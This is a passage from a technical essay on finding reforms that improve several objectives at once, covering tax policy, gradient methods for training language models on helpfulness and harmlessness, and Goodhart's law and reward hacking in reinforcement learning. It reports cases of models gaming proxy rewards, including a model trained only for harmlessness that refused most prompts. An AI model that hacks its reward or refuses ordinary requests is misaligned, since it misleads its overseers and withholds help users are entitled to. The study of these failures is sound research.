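Giving every taxpayer a veto favours whoever does well under the present system. In the Indian data, shifting a rupee of revenue from the tax on cereals to the tax on clothing would benefit the seven poorer groups and hurt the two richest. Ahmad and Stern show that this shift is an improvement if a rupee is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The veto rule would block it however much the poor gained. If the present distribution is unjust, requiring unanimous consent to change it seems to wrongly protect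 the injustice.

The reply is that the test is only meant to find reforms that leave nobody worse off. People who disagree about how much the rich should pay can all support such a reform. When the test finds none, any further small reform has losers, so choosing one requires a judgement about whose gains matter more. That doesn't show that the system is fair or that the government should leave it alone. I think this answers the objection to the test, but the objection still holds against a government that treats the veto as a rule for all tax policy.

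Ahmad and Stern point out that someone who cares a lot about equality might give negative weight to further gains for the very rich. Such a person could reject a reform that makes everyone better off. This doesn't help to defend the Indian taxes, though, because the weights that would justify them were also negative for the poorest group.

### More realistic taxpayers

The earlier tests leave out several complications, such as changes in wages when taxes alter how much people work. *A general theory of inverse welfare functions* (Bergstrom and Dodds, 2026) extends the welfare-weight test to many of them. The main requirement is that revenue respond approximately linearly to small tax changes, so that the effect of two changes together is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

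This can hold even if the schedule has kinks. Where the marginal rate jumps up, many people choose to earn the amount at the kink, and they stay there after a small reform. Where the rate drops, some people are indifferent between two different incomes, and a small reform can make them switch. The number who switch depends on the tax at the two incomes and not on the marginal rates, so the effect on revenue is still linear. The method also covers people who can choose only between, say, full-time work, part-time work and no work.

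If wages change, a tax on one group also affects others. Each group's welfare weight then depends on the other groups' weights, so Bergstrom and Dodds have to solve for all of them together. As before, the signs of the weights determine whether the tax system is efficient. In their simulations of the US income tax, including these complications changed the weights substantially and could change the conclusion about efficiency.

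They also find cases in which no weights fit, even negative ones. This typically happens when the government can tax more choices than there are ways in which people differ. Suppose people differ only in how productive they are, but the government taxes both their earnings and their savings. There are then more independent ways to change the tax system than kinds of people to weight. In a standard model of this kind, a government often could not justify a tax on savings even if it wanted to make some people as badly off as possible.

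## Neural networks and language models trained on several objectives: computing a common improving direction

The tax studies look for a single reform, but training a neural network takes thousands of small steps, and each step needs a new direction. The controls are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a language model can have billions of them. The utilities are the training objectives, usually only a few. (Most papers in this field minimise losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.) With so many more controls than utilities, a common improving direction nearly always exists, so the problem is to choose a good one and compute it quickly.

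The usual approach is to add up the objectives and follow the gradient of the sum. Suppose two objectives have gradients g_1 = (4, 0) and g_2 = (−1, 1). Following their sum, (3, 1), raises the first objective at rate 12 but lowers the second at rate 2, because the longer first gradient outweighs the second.

### The shortest vector in the gradient hull

Fliege and colleagues build on a method that Fliege and Svaiter published in 2000. At each step, it picks the v that maximises

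(the smallest g_i·v) − ½|v|².

The first term is the rate that v guarantees to every objective. Without the second term, the value could grow without limit as v gets longer. If a unit direction guarantees rate r, scaling it to length ℓ gives a value of ℓr − ℓ²/2. This is greatest at ℓ = r, where it equals r²/2. So the best v points in the direction with the largest guaranteed rate, and its length equals that rate. Because the largest guaranteed rate is the margin, v is the point of the gradient hull nearest the origin. If no common improving direction exists, r is never positive, so the best length is zero and the algorithm stops.

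Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, also constructs a common direction and proves that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Machine learning researchers have adopted his name for it, MGDA. The idea is older than either paper, and Hu and colleagues trace it back to Mukai in 1980. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every objective.
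2. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible.
3. If its length is zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, move a small distance along it.

With two gradients, the weight on the first is g_2·(g_2 − g_1) / |g_1 − g_2|², clipped to the range from 0 to 1. In the example the weight is 6/26, and the shortest vector is about (0.15, 0.77). Moving along it raises both objectives at the same rate, 0.62, because it is perpendicular to the segment between the gradients. In general, every objective with a positive weight rises at the same rate, and the others rise at least as fast.

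With m objectives, step 2 is a quadratic programme in m unknowns. It depends on the gradients only through their dot products, so once those are computed, solving it is no harder for a model with a billion parameters than for one with two.

Linear programming can also find a common improving direction. *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (Della Santa, 2024) starts from an existing method that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1 and maximises the smallest rate. In the example, this method gives v = (0.2, 1), which lies along the shortest vector because both methods make the two rates equal. With more controls, the two methods can give different directions.

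Della Santa objects that the linear programme can return a direction almost perpendicular to a long gradient, but so can the shortest-vector method. If g_1 were (400, 0), both methods would move along (1, 401), which is 89.9° from g_1. The new linear programme scales the gradients to unit length in its constraints and favours directions close to the gradient of the sum. At a Pareto-stationary point where some direction raises at least one objective and lowers none, it returns such a direction instead of stopping.

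Planning problems can also have several rewards. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, considers robots that sometimes need a reset after a mistake they can't undo, and treats the number of resets as a second reward alongside the main task. The thesis develops a search called direct-cone policy optimization, which finds Pareto-optimal stochastic policies for problems with several rewards. A stochastic policy chooses actions at random with set probabilities.

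### Combining gradients in deep networks

According to Hu and colleagues, Sener and Koltun were the first to treat multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, as a multi-objective problem. They applied MGDA to it in 2018, and many other rules for combining gradients followed.

PCGrad (2020) finds pairs of gradients more than 90° apart and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, g_1 becomes (2, 2) and g_2 becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), raises the objectives at rates 8 and 1. With two gradients, the method always avoids a conflict unless they are exactly opposed, but with three or more, removing one conflict can bring back another.

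CAGrad, from 2021, chooses the vector with the best guaranteed rate among those within a distance c|g_0| of the average gradient g_0, where c is below one. This keeps the update close to the average, but it doesn't ensure that every objective rises. In the example, the second objective rises if c = 0.5 and falls if c = 0.4.

Nash-MTL, from 2022, chooses the direction that maximises the product of the objectives' rates of improvement. Changing the units of one objective multiplies this product by a constant, so the chosen direction stays the same.

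The table gives the rates of improvement in the example for a step of unit length.

| Rule | Rate of first objective | Rate of second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| PCGrad | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| Nash-MTL | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| Shortest vector | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Hu and colleagues show that three of these rules belong to one family. Each maximises a type of average of the objectives' rates of improvement, minus the same penalty on the direction's length. The ordinary average gives the plain sum, the geometric average gives Nash-MTL, and the minimum gives the shortest vector. In that order, the rules put increasing emphasis on the objective that gains least.

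Two papers from 2022 questioned whether such methods help in practice. Kurin and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that a plain sum of the task losses with standard regularisation did as well as the specialised methods. Xin and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that these methods gave no gain over a weighted sum with well-tuned weights.

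Where the gradient of a weighted sum of the objectives is zero, the weights are multipliers, so the point is Pareto-stationary. Training on a weighted sum may lower some objectives along the way, but it leads to the same kind of point as following the shortest vector, and often only the final network matters.

A weighted sum can fail to rank an undominated network first, however the weights are tuned. Suppose three networks score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another, but with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the third network's weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5.

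### How fast the methods converge

Hu and colleagues prove a general result about directions that belong to the gradient hull and lower no objective to first order. Let d = λ_1 g_1 + … + λ_m g_m be such a direction. Taking the dot product of both sides with d gives

|d|² = λ_1 (g_1·d) + … + λ_m (g_m·d) ≤ g_1·d + … + g_m·d,

because no rate is negative and no weight is greater than one. The sum of the objectives therefore rises along d at a rate of at least |d|².

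Suppose that the gradient of this sum changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of d/L then raises the sum by at least |d|²/(2L). If the sum can't rise by more than D in total, the squared lengths of the directions used in T steps add up to at most 2LD, so the shortest of them is no longer than

√(2LD/T).

Each d is in the gradient hull, so the hull's distance from the origin is at most |d|. At the best step so far, this distance is also at most √(2LD/T). This bound approaches zero at a rate of 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

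Fliege and colleagues had already proved the 1/√T rate for the shortest vector. For concave objectives, they proved a faster rate of 1/T for the remaining gap in a weighted sum of the objectives, where the weights come from the run. For strongly concave objectives, the distance to the final point shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, as in the room example. Both faster rates assume the algorithm converges to a single point.

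The result of Hu and colleagues applies to any method whose directions meet the two conditions, including a mixture of methods that changes from step to step. Such directions are easy to produce by taking any point in the gradient hull, finding the nearest direction that lowers no objective, and scaling that direction to lie in the hull. In the example, the average gradient (1.5, 0.5) becomes (1, 1) before scaling. The direction (1, 1) raises the first objective at rate 4 and the second at rate 0, so once scaled it meets the conditions of the theorem but not the strict rule that every objective must rise.

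Methods with the same guarantee can reach different solutions. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to predict people's income from census data, with one objective for accuracy and two for fairness between groups. MGDA reached an accuracy of 75.7%, with gaps between groups of 61.0 and 7.6 percentage points on the two fairness measures. A method that projects the average gradient, as above, did better on all three measures, with an accuracy of 79.0% and gaps of 54.0 and 6.2 points.

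### Short gradients and noisy gradients

The shortest vector depends most on the shortest gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 0.1, the longer one gets a weight of only 0.0001, and the shortest vector raises both objectives at a rate of about 0.01. The plain sum of the gradients also raises the second objective at 0.01, but it raises the first at 100. With the shortest vector, every objective is still guaranteed to rise, but one that has almost stopped improving can slow all the others. If its gradient reaches zero, the algorithm stops.

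A gradient may also be short only because of the objective's units, so changing the units can change which direction the method chooses.

Opposed gradients also lead to a short update. Hu and colleagues simulated ten clients who jointly train an image classifier without sharing their data, and an attacker who submits the reverse of one client's gradient with some noise. MGDA rules out updates that would worsen any objective, including the attacker's. It gave the two opposed gradients weights near one half, so the update was tiny and the network learned little. Capping the weight on any one gradient made the update larger and the network more accurate for each client, but some updates then made some objectives worse.

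Noise is a more serious problem because it affects the guarantee of improvement. An exact gradient requires all the training data, so each step uses an estimate from a small random sample. As in the case with three utilities, errors as large as the margin can leave no direction that improves every objective. The margin shrinks near a Pareto-stationary point, but the sampling noise may not.

Noise can also hide a conflict. Suppose the true gradients are (1, 0, 0, …) and (−1, 0, 0, …), so no direction improves both objectives, and each estimate contains independent noise of length 3. In a space with very many dimensions, the noise in each estimate is almost perpendicular to both true gradients and to the noise in the other estimate. The estimated gradients are then only about 96° apart, and their shortest weighted average has a length of about 2.1 instead of zero, so the algorithm doesn't stop.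 This vector is almost entirely noise, and moving along it barely changes either objective to first order. Hu and colleagues leave noisy gradients to future work, though others have studied versions of MGDA designed to handle them.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Language models trained on human preferences are a harder test. Developers usually first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses by how much people would like them. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness give two objectives, which conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous.

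*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts MGDA to this problem. Its method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length or squared length before finding the shortest vector, so objectives with longer gradients rise faster. With two conflicting gradients, dividing by the squared length gives the same direction as PCGrad, since both methods raise each objective at a rate proportional to its gradient's squared length.

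They trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and scored its responses to test prompts from the same dataset:

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
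| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Training on only one objective made the other much worse. Every method that used both objectives improved both, though Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, barely improved harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect the model already nearly met the limit, so the limit did little to improve harmlessness further.

The comparison between MGDA and Fast RL fits the 2022 criticism. Fast RL adds up the rewards with weights that change during training. On the first set of prompts, MGDA did slightly better than Fast RL on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. On the second set, Fast RL did better on both. GAPO beat both methods on both sets, so in this experiment rescaling the gradients mattered more than using the shortest vector.

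In a second version, users choose each objective's weight, and the update is the weighted sum of the gradients after scaling them to unit length. This version can lower an objective. If the two gradients are 135° apart, an objective falls when its weight is below about 0.41. This version usually gave better results than adding up the rewards directly at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse results at 0.2 and 0.8.

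To save memory, Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer. The angles between these gradients may differ from those between the full gradients, so even without noise, the proof that GAPO raises both objectives doesn't strictly apply to the whole model.

### Choosing weights without the gradients

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues that methods such as MGDA and CAGrad require too much computation for large language models. It estimates about 10^12 operations per step for ten objectives and ten billion parameters. A modern graphics processor can do that many in less than a second, so I think memory is the bigger obstacle. Ten gradients of this size take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

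Their method, PAMA, avoids both problems by choosing the weights from the advantages of each response. A response's advantage on an objective is its reward minus the expected reward. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero and then finds the weights that minimize the weighted average of the advantages. For a single response, all the weight goes to the smallest advantage. Training therefore reinforces a response only if it is better than expected on every objective, so the requirement to do well on every objective applies to responses instead of directions.

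This veto would raise every objective if training could shift probability towards each response in proportion to its smallest advantage, counted as zero unless all the response's advantages are positive. Each expected reward would then rise at a rate equal to the average product of its own advantage and the smallest one, and the zero rule ensures that this product is never negative. A real network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so it only approximates this case.

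The veto also wastes more responses as objectives are added, because each additional independent objective roughly halves the share that pass, as it does for random changes.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point and claim that, until then, each step improves every objective. I doubt the second claim. The shortest combined gradient improves every objective because its length is minimal, but PAMA minimises only an upper bound on that length.

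Each experiment paired response length with one other objective: positive sentiment in film reviews for GPT-2 (125 million parameters), humour for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and harmlessness for LLaMA-2 (7 billion). PAMA raised both rewards in all three. A fixed weighted sum made less progress on sentiment, barely improved humour and settled at a lower level of harmlessness. The third method was MGDA-UB, Sener and Koltun's approximation to MGDA, which takes less compute. It lowered both humour and length on GPT-2 XL.

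Following the true shortest vector with exact gradients and short enough steps could not have lowered either reward. The failure therefore points to the approximation, the noise or the step size. These pairs of objectives are also an easier test than helpfulness and harmlessness, since a response can easily be both long and harmless.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, without a reward model. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. With two objectives, each pair has two labels, which may differ.

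Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply CAGrad to this kind of training in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. One of their tasks is to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges decide which of two summaries is better, and the shorter one always counts as more concise. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the summary judged better is the longer one.

When the quality and conciseness labels for a pair disagree, a change that raises one objective on that pair lowers the other. At the start of training, the gradients are therefore a + b for quality and a − b for conciseness, where a comes from the pairs whose labels agree and b from the pairs whose labels disagree. If a is zero, the gradients are exact opposites, so any common improvement depends on the pairs whose labels agree.

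As a rough illustration, suppose that a and b are perpendicular and their lengths are in the ratio 40 to 60. The gradients of quality and conciseness are then (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5). Equal weights raise both objectives, but giving quality a weight of 0.8 produces the direction (1, 0.9), which lowers conciseness at a rate of 0.35. With the same weights, CAGrad with c = 0.4 raises quality at a rate of 1.98 and conciseness at a rate of 0.62.

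Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their method, RACO, with a weighted sum of the preference losses and with AMoPO, which adjusts the objective weights during training. They trained Qwen3-4B with several weightings of the objectives and tested it on 2,000 held-out pairs. When the weights were unequal, the weighted sum and AMoPO generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. On Llama 3.1 8B with a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

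RACO also limits how far CAGrad can correct the weighted sum. Noisy preference data can make CAGrad put too much weight on the objective the user cares less about. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the correction uses 0.3 and 0.7. RACO reduces the 0.7 to the user's 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. At these user weights, the limit improved the results on both objectives.

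The results on safety were less one-sided. Chen and colleagues trained four Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used GPT-5.1 to compare the responses, with priority given to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons against each of the other methods. With more weight on harmlessness, it sometimes won fewer than half, and in one case only 43%. Its responses were then slightly less harmless than those of the other methods, but much more helpful.

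These experiments are some evidence against the 2022 criticism, because RACO did better than a weighted sum across a range of weights. But Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to stationary points of the same weighted loss that the weighted sum minimises, so the theory doesn't explain why RACO should produce a better model. The two methods may reach different stationary points, or training may stop before they reach one. Tuning c, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model, may also have helped. The experiments with language models don't settle the dispute, since methods that handle conflicts explicitly did better in some of them but showed little advantage over weighted sums in others.

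### Ranking attempts by dominance

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train language models that use tools such as search engines, with the objectives of answering correctly and making few tool calls. Their method, ParetoPO, has two stages. The first maximises a weighted sum of the rewards and strengthens the training signal when the model finds new combinations of accuracy and efficiency that no earlier result dominates.

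The second stage compares several attempts at the same question. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank 1 get rank 2, and so on. For example, a correct answer with two tool calls ranks above a correct answer with four, which ranks above a wrong answer with five. Training reinforces attempts according to their rank, and user weights affect only the order within a rank.

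The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency than static and heuristic alternatives on mathematical problems and on questions that require several steps of research. Its theory shows that the expected update has a non-negative dot product with every direction that lowers neither objective, so by the bipolar theorem the expected update is in the gradient cone. But a update in this cone can still lower an objective, as the plain sum (3, 1) lowers the second objective in the first example. So neither the theory nor the better trade-offs establish that both objectives rise at every step.

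### When the rewards rise but the quality does not

The responses may not be better even if both rewards rise. In the GAPO experiments, the model trained only for harmlessness got the highest harmlessness score by refusing to answer most prompts. The helpfulness reward revealed this problem, but a fault that neither reward model detects would not affect the scores.

Li and colleagues scored the trained models with the same reward models they had used in training, so a model that had learned to exploit errors in the reward models would have scored well. As a check, they asked GPT-4o to judge responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. The version of GAPO that divides gradients by their length did well on both sets. GPT-4o also rated it clearly above the version that divides by the squared length, although the reward models had given the two much closer scores.

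Adding more reward models helps only if they measure something the existing ones miss. Suppose people also care about accuracy, and its gradient lies outside the gradient cone of the learned rewards. Then, if any direction raises all the learned rewards, some direction raises them all while making the responses less accurate.

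## Reinforcement learning with a reward known only to within an angle

A reward model that misses something people care about may still be roughly right. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) consider a designer who has a proxy for the true reward and knows that the angle between the two is at most θ. Every reward within θ of the proxy is a candidate, so there are infinitely many, but a single inequality shows whether a change improves them all.

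Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, exam results usually reflect what students know, but students who badly need high marks may cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on a proxy reward will first raise the true reward and then lower it.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on both. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For each pair of a state and an action, the visit frequency is the expected number of times that the agent takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. If η is the list of these frequencies and R the list of rewards, the policy's expected total reward is

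J_R = η·R.

This is linear in η, so each reward has the same gradient at every policy, as with utilities over lotteries.

The possible lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. With S states and A actions, there are SA frequencies. The polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions because each state adds one equation, which requires the agent to act in that state exactly as often as it arrives there.

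For example, suppose a robot vacuum cleaner spends half its time on carpet and half on tiles, whatever its policy, and can run at low or high power on each. Its policy is a point (x, y) in a square, where x is the share of its carpet time at high power and y is the same for tiles. The proxy reward is the amount of dust it collects, represented by the unit vector R = (0.96, 0.28).

As with lotteries, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how any two policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project each reward onto the directions in which policies can move, and measure the angle between the projections. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. From here on, R is the projected proxy.

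### The sin θ test

The candidates form a circular cone around R, or a wedge if there are only two dimensions. Suppose a unit direction v makes an angle φ with R. The candidate that does worst along v is on the opposite side of R from v, at an angle of φ + θ from v. So v raises every candidate exactly when φ + θ is less than 90°. The improvement cone is therefore circular too, with half-angle 90° − θ. (It is the dual cone of the candidates without its boundary.) Since R·v = |R| cos φ, the condition is

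R·v > sin θ |R|.

If θ is 30°, a direction improves every candidate when it raises the proxy at more than half the greatest possible rate. At 60° it must raise the proxy at more than 87% of that rate, and at 90° no direction improves every candidate.

Because rewards are linear, the test also works for large changes. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some candidate ranks policy A above policy B exactly when

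(J_R(B) − J_R(A)) / |η_B − η_A| < sin θ |R|.

The proxy's own direction passes the test whenever θ is below 90° and the policy is inside the polytope, where it can move in any direction. Random directions rarely pass if there are many dimensions. When θ is at most 45°, all the vectors of length one or less in the improvement cone fit inside a ball of radius cos θ. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the n-th power of its radius, so the share of directions that pass is at most

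cosⁿ θ ≤ exp(−n sin² θ / 2).

The exponential bound also holds for larger angles. At θ = 30°, the exact share of directions that improve every candidate reward is one third in two dimensions, 25% in three, 5.9% in ten, and about one in 20 million in 100 dimensions.

This differs from the 2^−m law for randomly drawn utilities, which does not depend on the number of dimensions. Here each extra dimension adds candidates that tilt away from R in that dimension, and a random direction must improve those too.

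### Where the path bends

Suppose the agent always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope this direction is R, and every candidate of unit length rises at a rate of at least cos θ. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to change direction.

The vacuum cleaner starts by choosing each power setting half the time, at (0.5, 0.5), and moves along R to about (1, 0.65). It now always uses high power on carpet, so it can raise the proxy further only by using high power more often on tiles. That direction is v = (0, 1), with R·v = 0.28. If θ is 30°, the test fails because 0.28 is below the threshold of 0.5. Under one candidate, about (0.97, −0.24), high power on tiles is slightly harmful, perhaps because it scatters the dust. The gain on carpet outweighed this harm until the bend, but no further gain on carpet is possible after it.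 If θ were 10°, the threshold would be 0.17 and the robot could safely continue to (1, 1).

A path can bend many times, but the proxy never rises faster per unit of distance after a bend than before it. If it did, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would be steeper than the earlier segment. The polytope is convex, so that line was available, and the agent would have taken it. Once a segment fails the test, all later segments therefore fail too. Early stopping means following the path up to the first segment that fails. (The paper's printed pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would continue only while the test fails. The theorem has it right.)

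### The best worst case

In the example, stopping at the bend also maximizes the robot's smallest gain across the candidates. If all candidates have length one, the gain at the bend is at least 0.45 under every candidate, while the smallest gain at (1, 1) is 0.37.

When the agent stops at the first bend, no other policy in the polytope has a better worst case. The agent has moved only along R until then, so the candidates at the edge of the cone have all gained the same amount and the others have gained more. Even the best available direction now fails the test, so any further move reduces the gain of some candidate at the edge, and therefore the smallest gain.

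Karwowski and colleagues claim that stopping maximises the worst-case reward along the path at whichever bend the test first fails. After the first bend this is not always true. Suppose the robot also cleans a rug, where it spends less time than on the other surfaces. Measure the three frequencies of high power from their starting values, and let them rise by at most 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. If R = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), the path goes from the origin to

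(0.3, 0.32, 0.24), then (0.3, 0.5, 0.375), then (0.3, 0.5, 0.5),

and the proxy rises at rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.48 on the three segments. With θ = 30°, the third segment fails the test. Yet the smallest gain of any candidate is 0.52 before that segment and 0.54 after it. Some candidates do lose on the last segment, but they had already gained more than the worst-off candidate, which is still gaining.

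Early stopping thus enforces the veto on every step, which does not always maximise the worst-off candidate's value. A second method in the paper maximises this worst case directly, over all policies. With R scaled to length one, it maximises the component of η along R minus tan θ times the component perpendicular to R. In the rug example, it ranks the end of the third segment above the start.

### How often the true reward falls

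To see how common Goodhart's law is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments of four kinds:

- grids in which the agent walks towards an exit;
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where the agent may slip;
- environments with random transitions between up to 512 states;
- trees in which half the branches end and the others lead back to the root.

For each environment, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly optimal. They varied the pressure in two ways, one of which adds a bonus for randomness and gradually reduces it.

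In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The fall tended to be larger when the angle between the rewards was larger, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference, which is consistent with the geometry because extra dimensions make random directions worse but not the direction of the proxy.

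The 19.3% figure depends on how the experiment generated its proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. But the same pattern occurs in larger systems. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which language models trained on a learned reward first improved and then got worse by the standard that the learned reward was meant to imitate.

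A sum of two rewards can also be a bad proxy. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and one for short ones. On a measure that allows four attempts at each problem, the model scored 0.22 when they added the two rewards and 0.58 when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

### What stopping early costs

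In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward never fell when they used early stopping. They had to approximate the path of steepest ascent, because the number of corners of the polytope grows exponentially with the number of states.

However, the method lost a lot of reward. The table shows how much true reward the agent lost by stopping early. Where the two training methods gave different results, the table shows both.

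| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

These figures exclude 320 runs in which the calculation broke down. In some runs the loss was negative, meaning that stopping early gave a better policy than training to the end. The loss tended to be smaller at smaller angles. At θ = 80° the proxy must rise at more than 98% of its maximum rate, so almost any bend in the path stops the agent.

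The losses are large because the method stops as soon as any candidate would fall. In the vacuum cleaner example, the candidates span 60°, and only those within 14° of one edge fall after the bend. By stopping, the robot forgoes 0.10 of a possible gain of 0.62 if the proxy is exactly right, and 0.26 of a possible 0.71 if the true reward is at the other edge of the cone. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential. That seems right, since a designer who could accept a small risk of a small loss would usually do better to continue.

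### Knowing the angle, and asking for more

Overestimating θ makes the agent stop sooner than it needs to, but underestimating it can remove the guarantee altogether. Suppose the designer of the vacuum cleaner believes that θ is at most 10°, but the true reward is 40° from the proxy, on the side where high power on tiles is harmful. The test then lets the robot continue past the bend, and the true reward falls by 0.14. Karwowski and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the agent does as much damage as one that never stops.

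They suggest two ways to estimate the angle. If the proxy was learned from data, the learning method and the amount of data give some idea of how accurate it is. If experts can judge the true reward at some expense, their judgements can be used to estimate the angle directly. Neither method is easy when the proxy leaves out something that nobody has thought of.

The designer can also use the test to decide when to learn more about the reward. Inside the polytope, following the proxy is an improvement under every candidate reward, so more information would not show that this step is a mistake, but it might at the bend where the test fails. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that requests a better estimate at that point, with a smaller θ, and then continues. They prove that if the estimates become exact in the limit, the procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after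 a finite number of requests. They leave practical versions to future work.

The designer may not need to learn the whole reward. To let the vacuum cleaner continue, it would be enough to keep the same proxy and reduce θ below 16°, or to establish reliably whether high power on tiles does more good than harm.

If the candidate rewards reflect incommensurable values instead of ignorance, there is no true reward to discover, and the agent must either stop or override some of the candidates.

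### No imperfect proxy is safe everywhere

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They show that, over all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. Raising a proxy is therefore guaranteed not to lower the true reward only in these trivial cases.

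The geometry of two gradients explains why. Let R_1 and R_2 be the projected rewards, at an angle φ greater than zero, and take

v = R_1/|R_1| − R_2/|R_2|.

Moving along v increases the first reward at rate |R_1|(1 − cos φ) and decreases the second at rate |R_2|(1 − cos φ). From any policy inside the polytope, a short enough step along v stays inside it. One reward rises while the other falls in a fraction φ/180° of all directions, so even for a proxy only 5° from the true reward, this happens in one direction out of 36.

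Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because these still fill a region of the polytope with nonzero volume. A policy inside that region can move a little in every direction.

The result is consistent with the guarantee for early stopping. It shows that some change would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but the agent does not have to make that change. Unless the two rewards are exactly opposed, some directions raise both, and early stopping restricts the agent to changes that pass the test for every candidate.

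With a finite set of policies, however, an imperfect proxy can be safe, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe, because any improvement in the proxy is at least 1 and the kitchen changes the true reward by at most 1. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

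Skalse and colleagues also state that for any finite set of policies whose visit frequencies are not all the same, every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the visit frequencies must also not all lie on one line. On a line, a non-trivial reward increases in one direction or the other, so any two such rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse order.

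The same paper extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. The value of a policy is not linear in the model, so the proof uses gradients. If some direction raises a policy's value under one model and lowers it under another, the two models rank some pair of policies oppositely. When the set of policies fills some volume, such a pair essentially always exists unless the models rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

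Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would score badly on its proxy reward and very well on the true reward. The two rewards therefore count as hackable, even though training is very unlikely to find that policy and nobody would object if it did. The definition also ignores the size of the disagreement, so an almost perfect proxy counts as hackable, just like a useless one.

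### From angles to correlations

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive. It instead calls a proxy reasonable if the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under some reference policy, such as the one already in use. It defines reward hacking as when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

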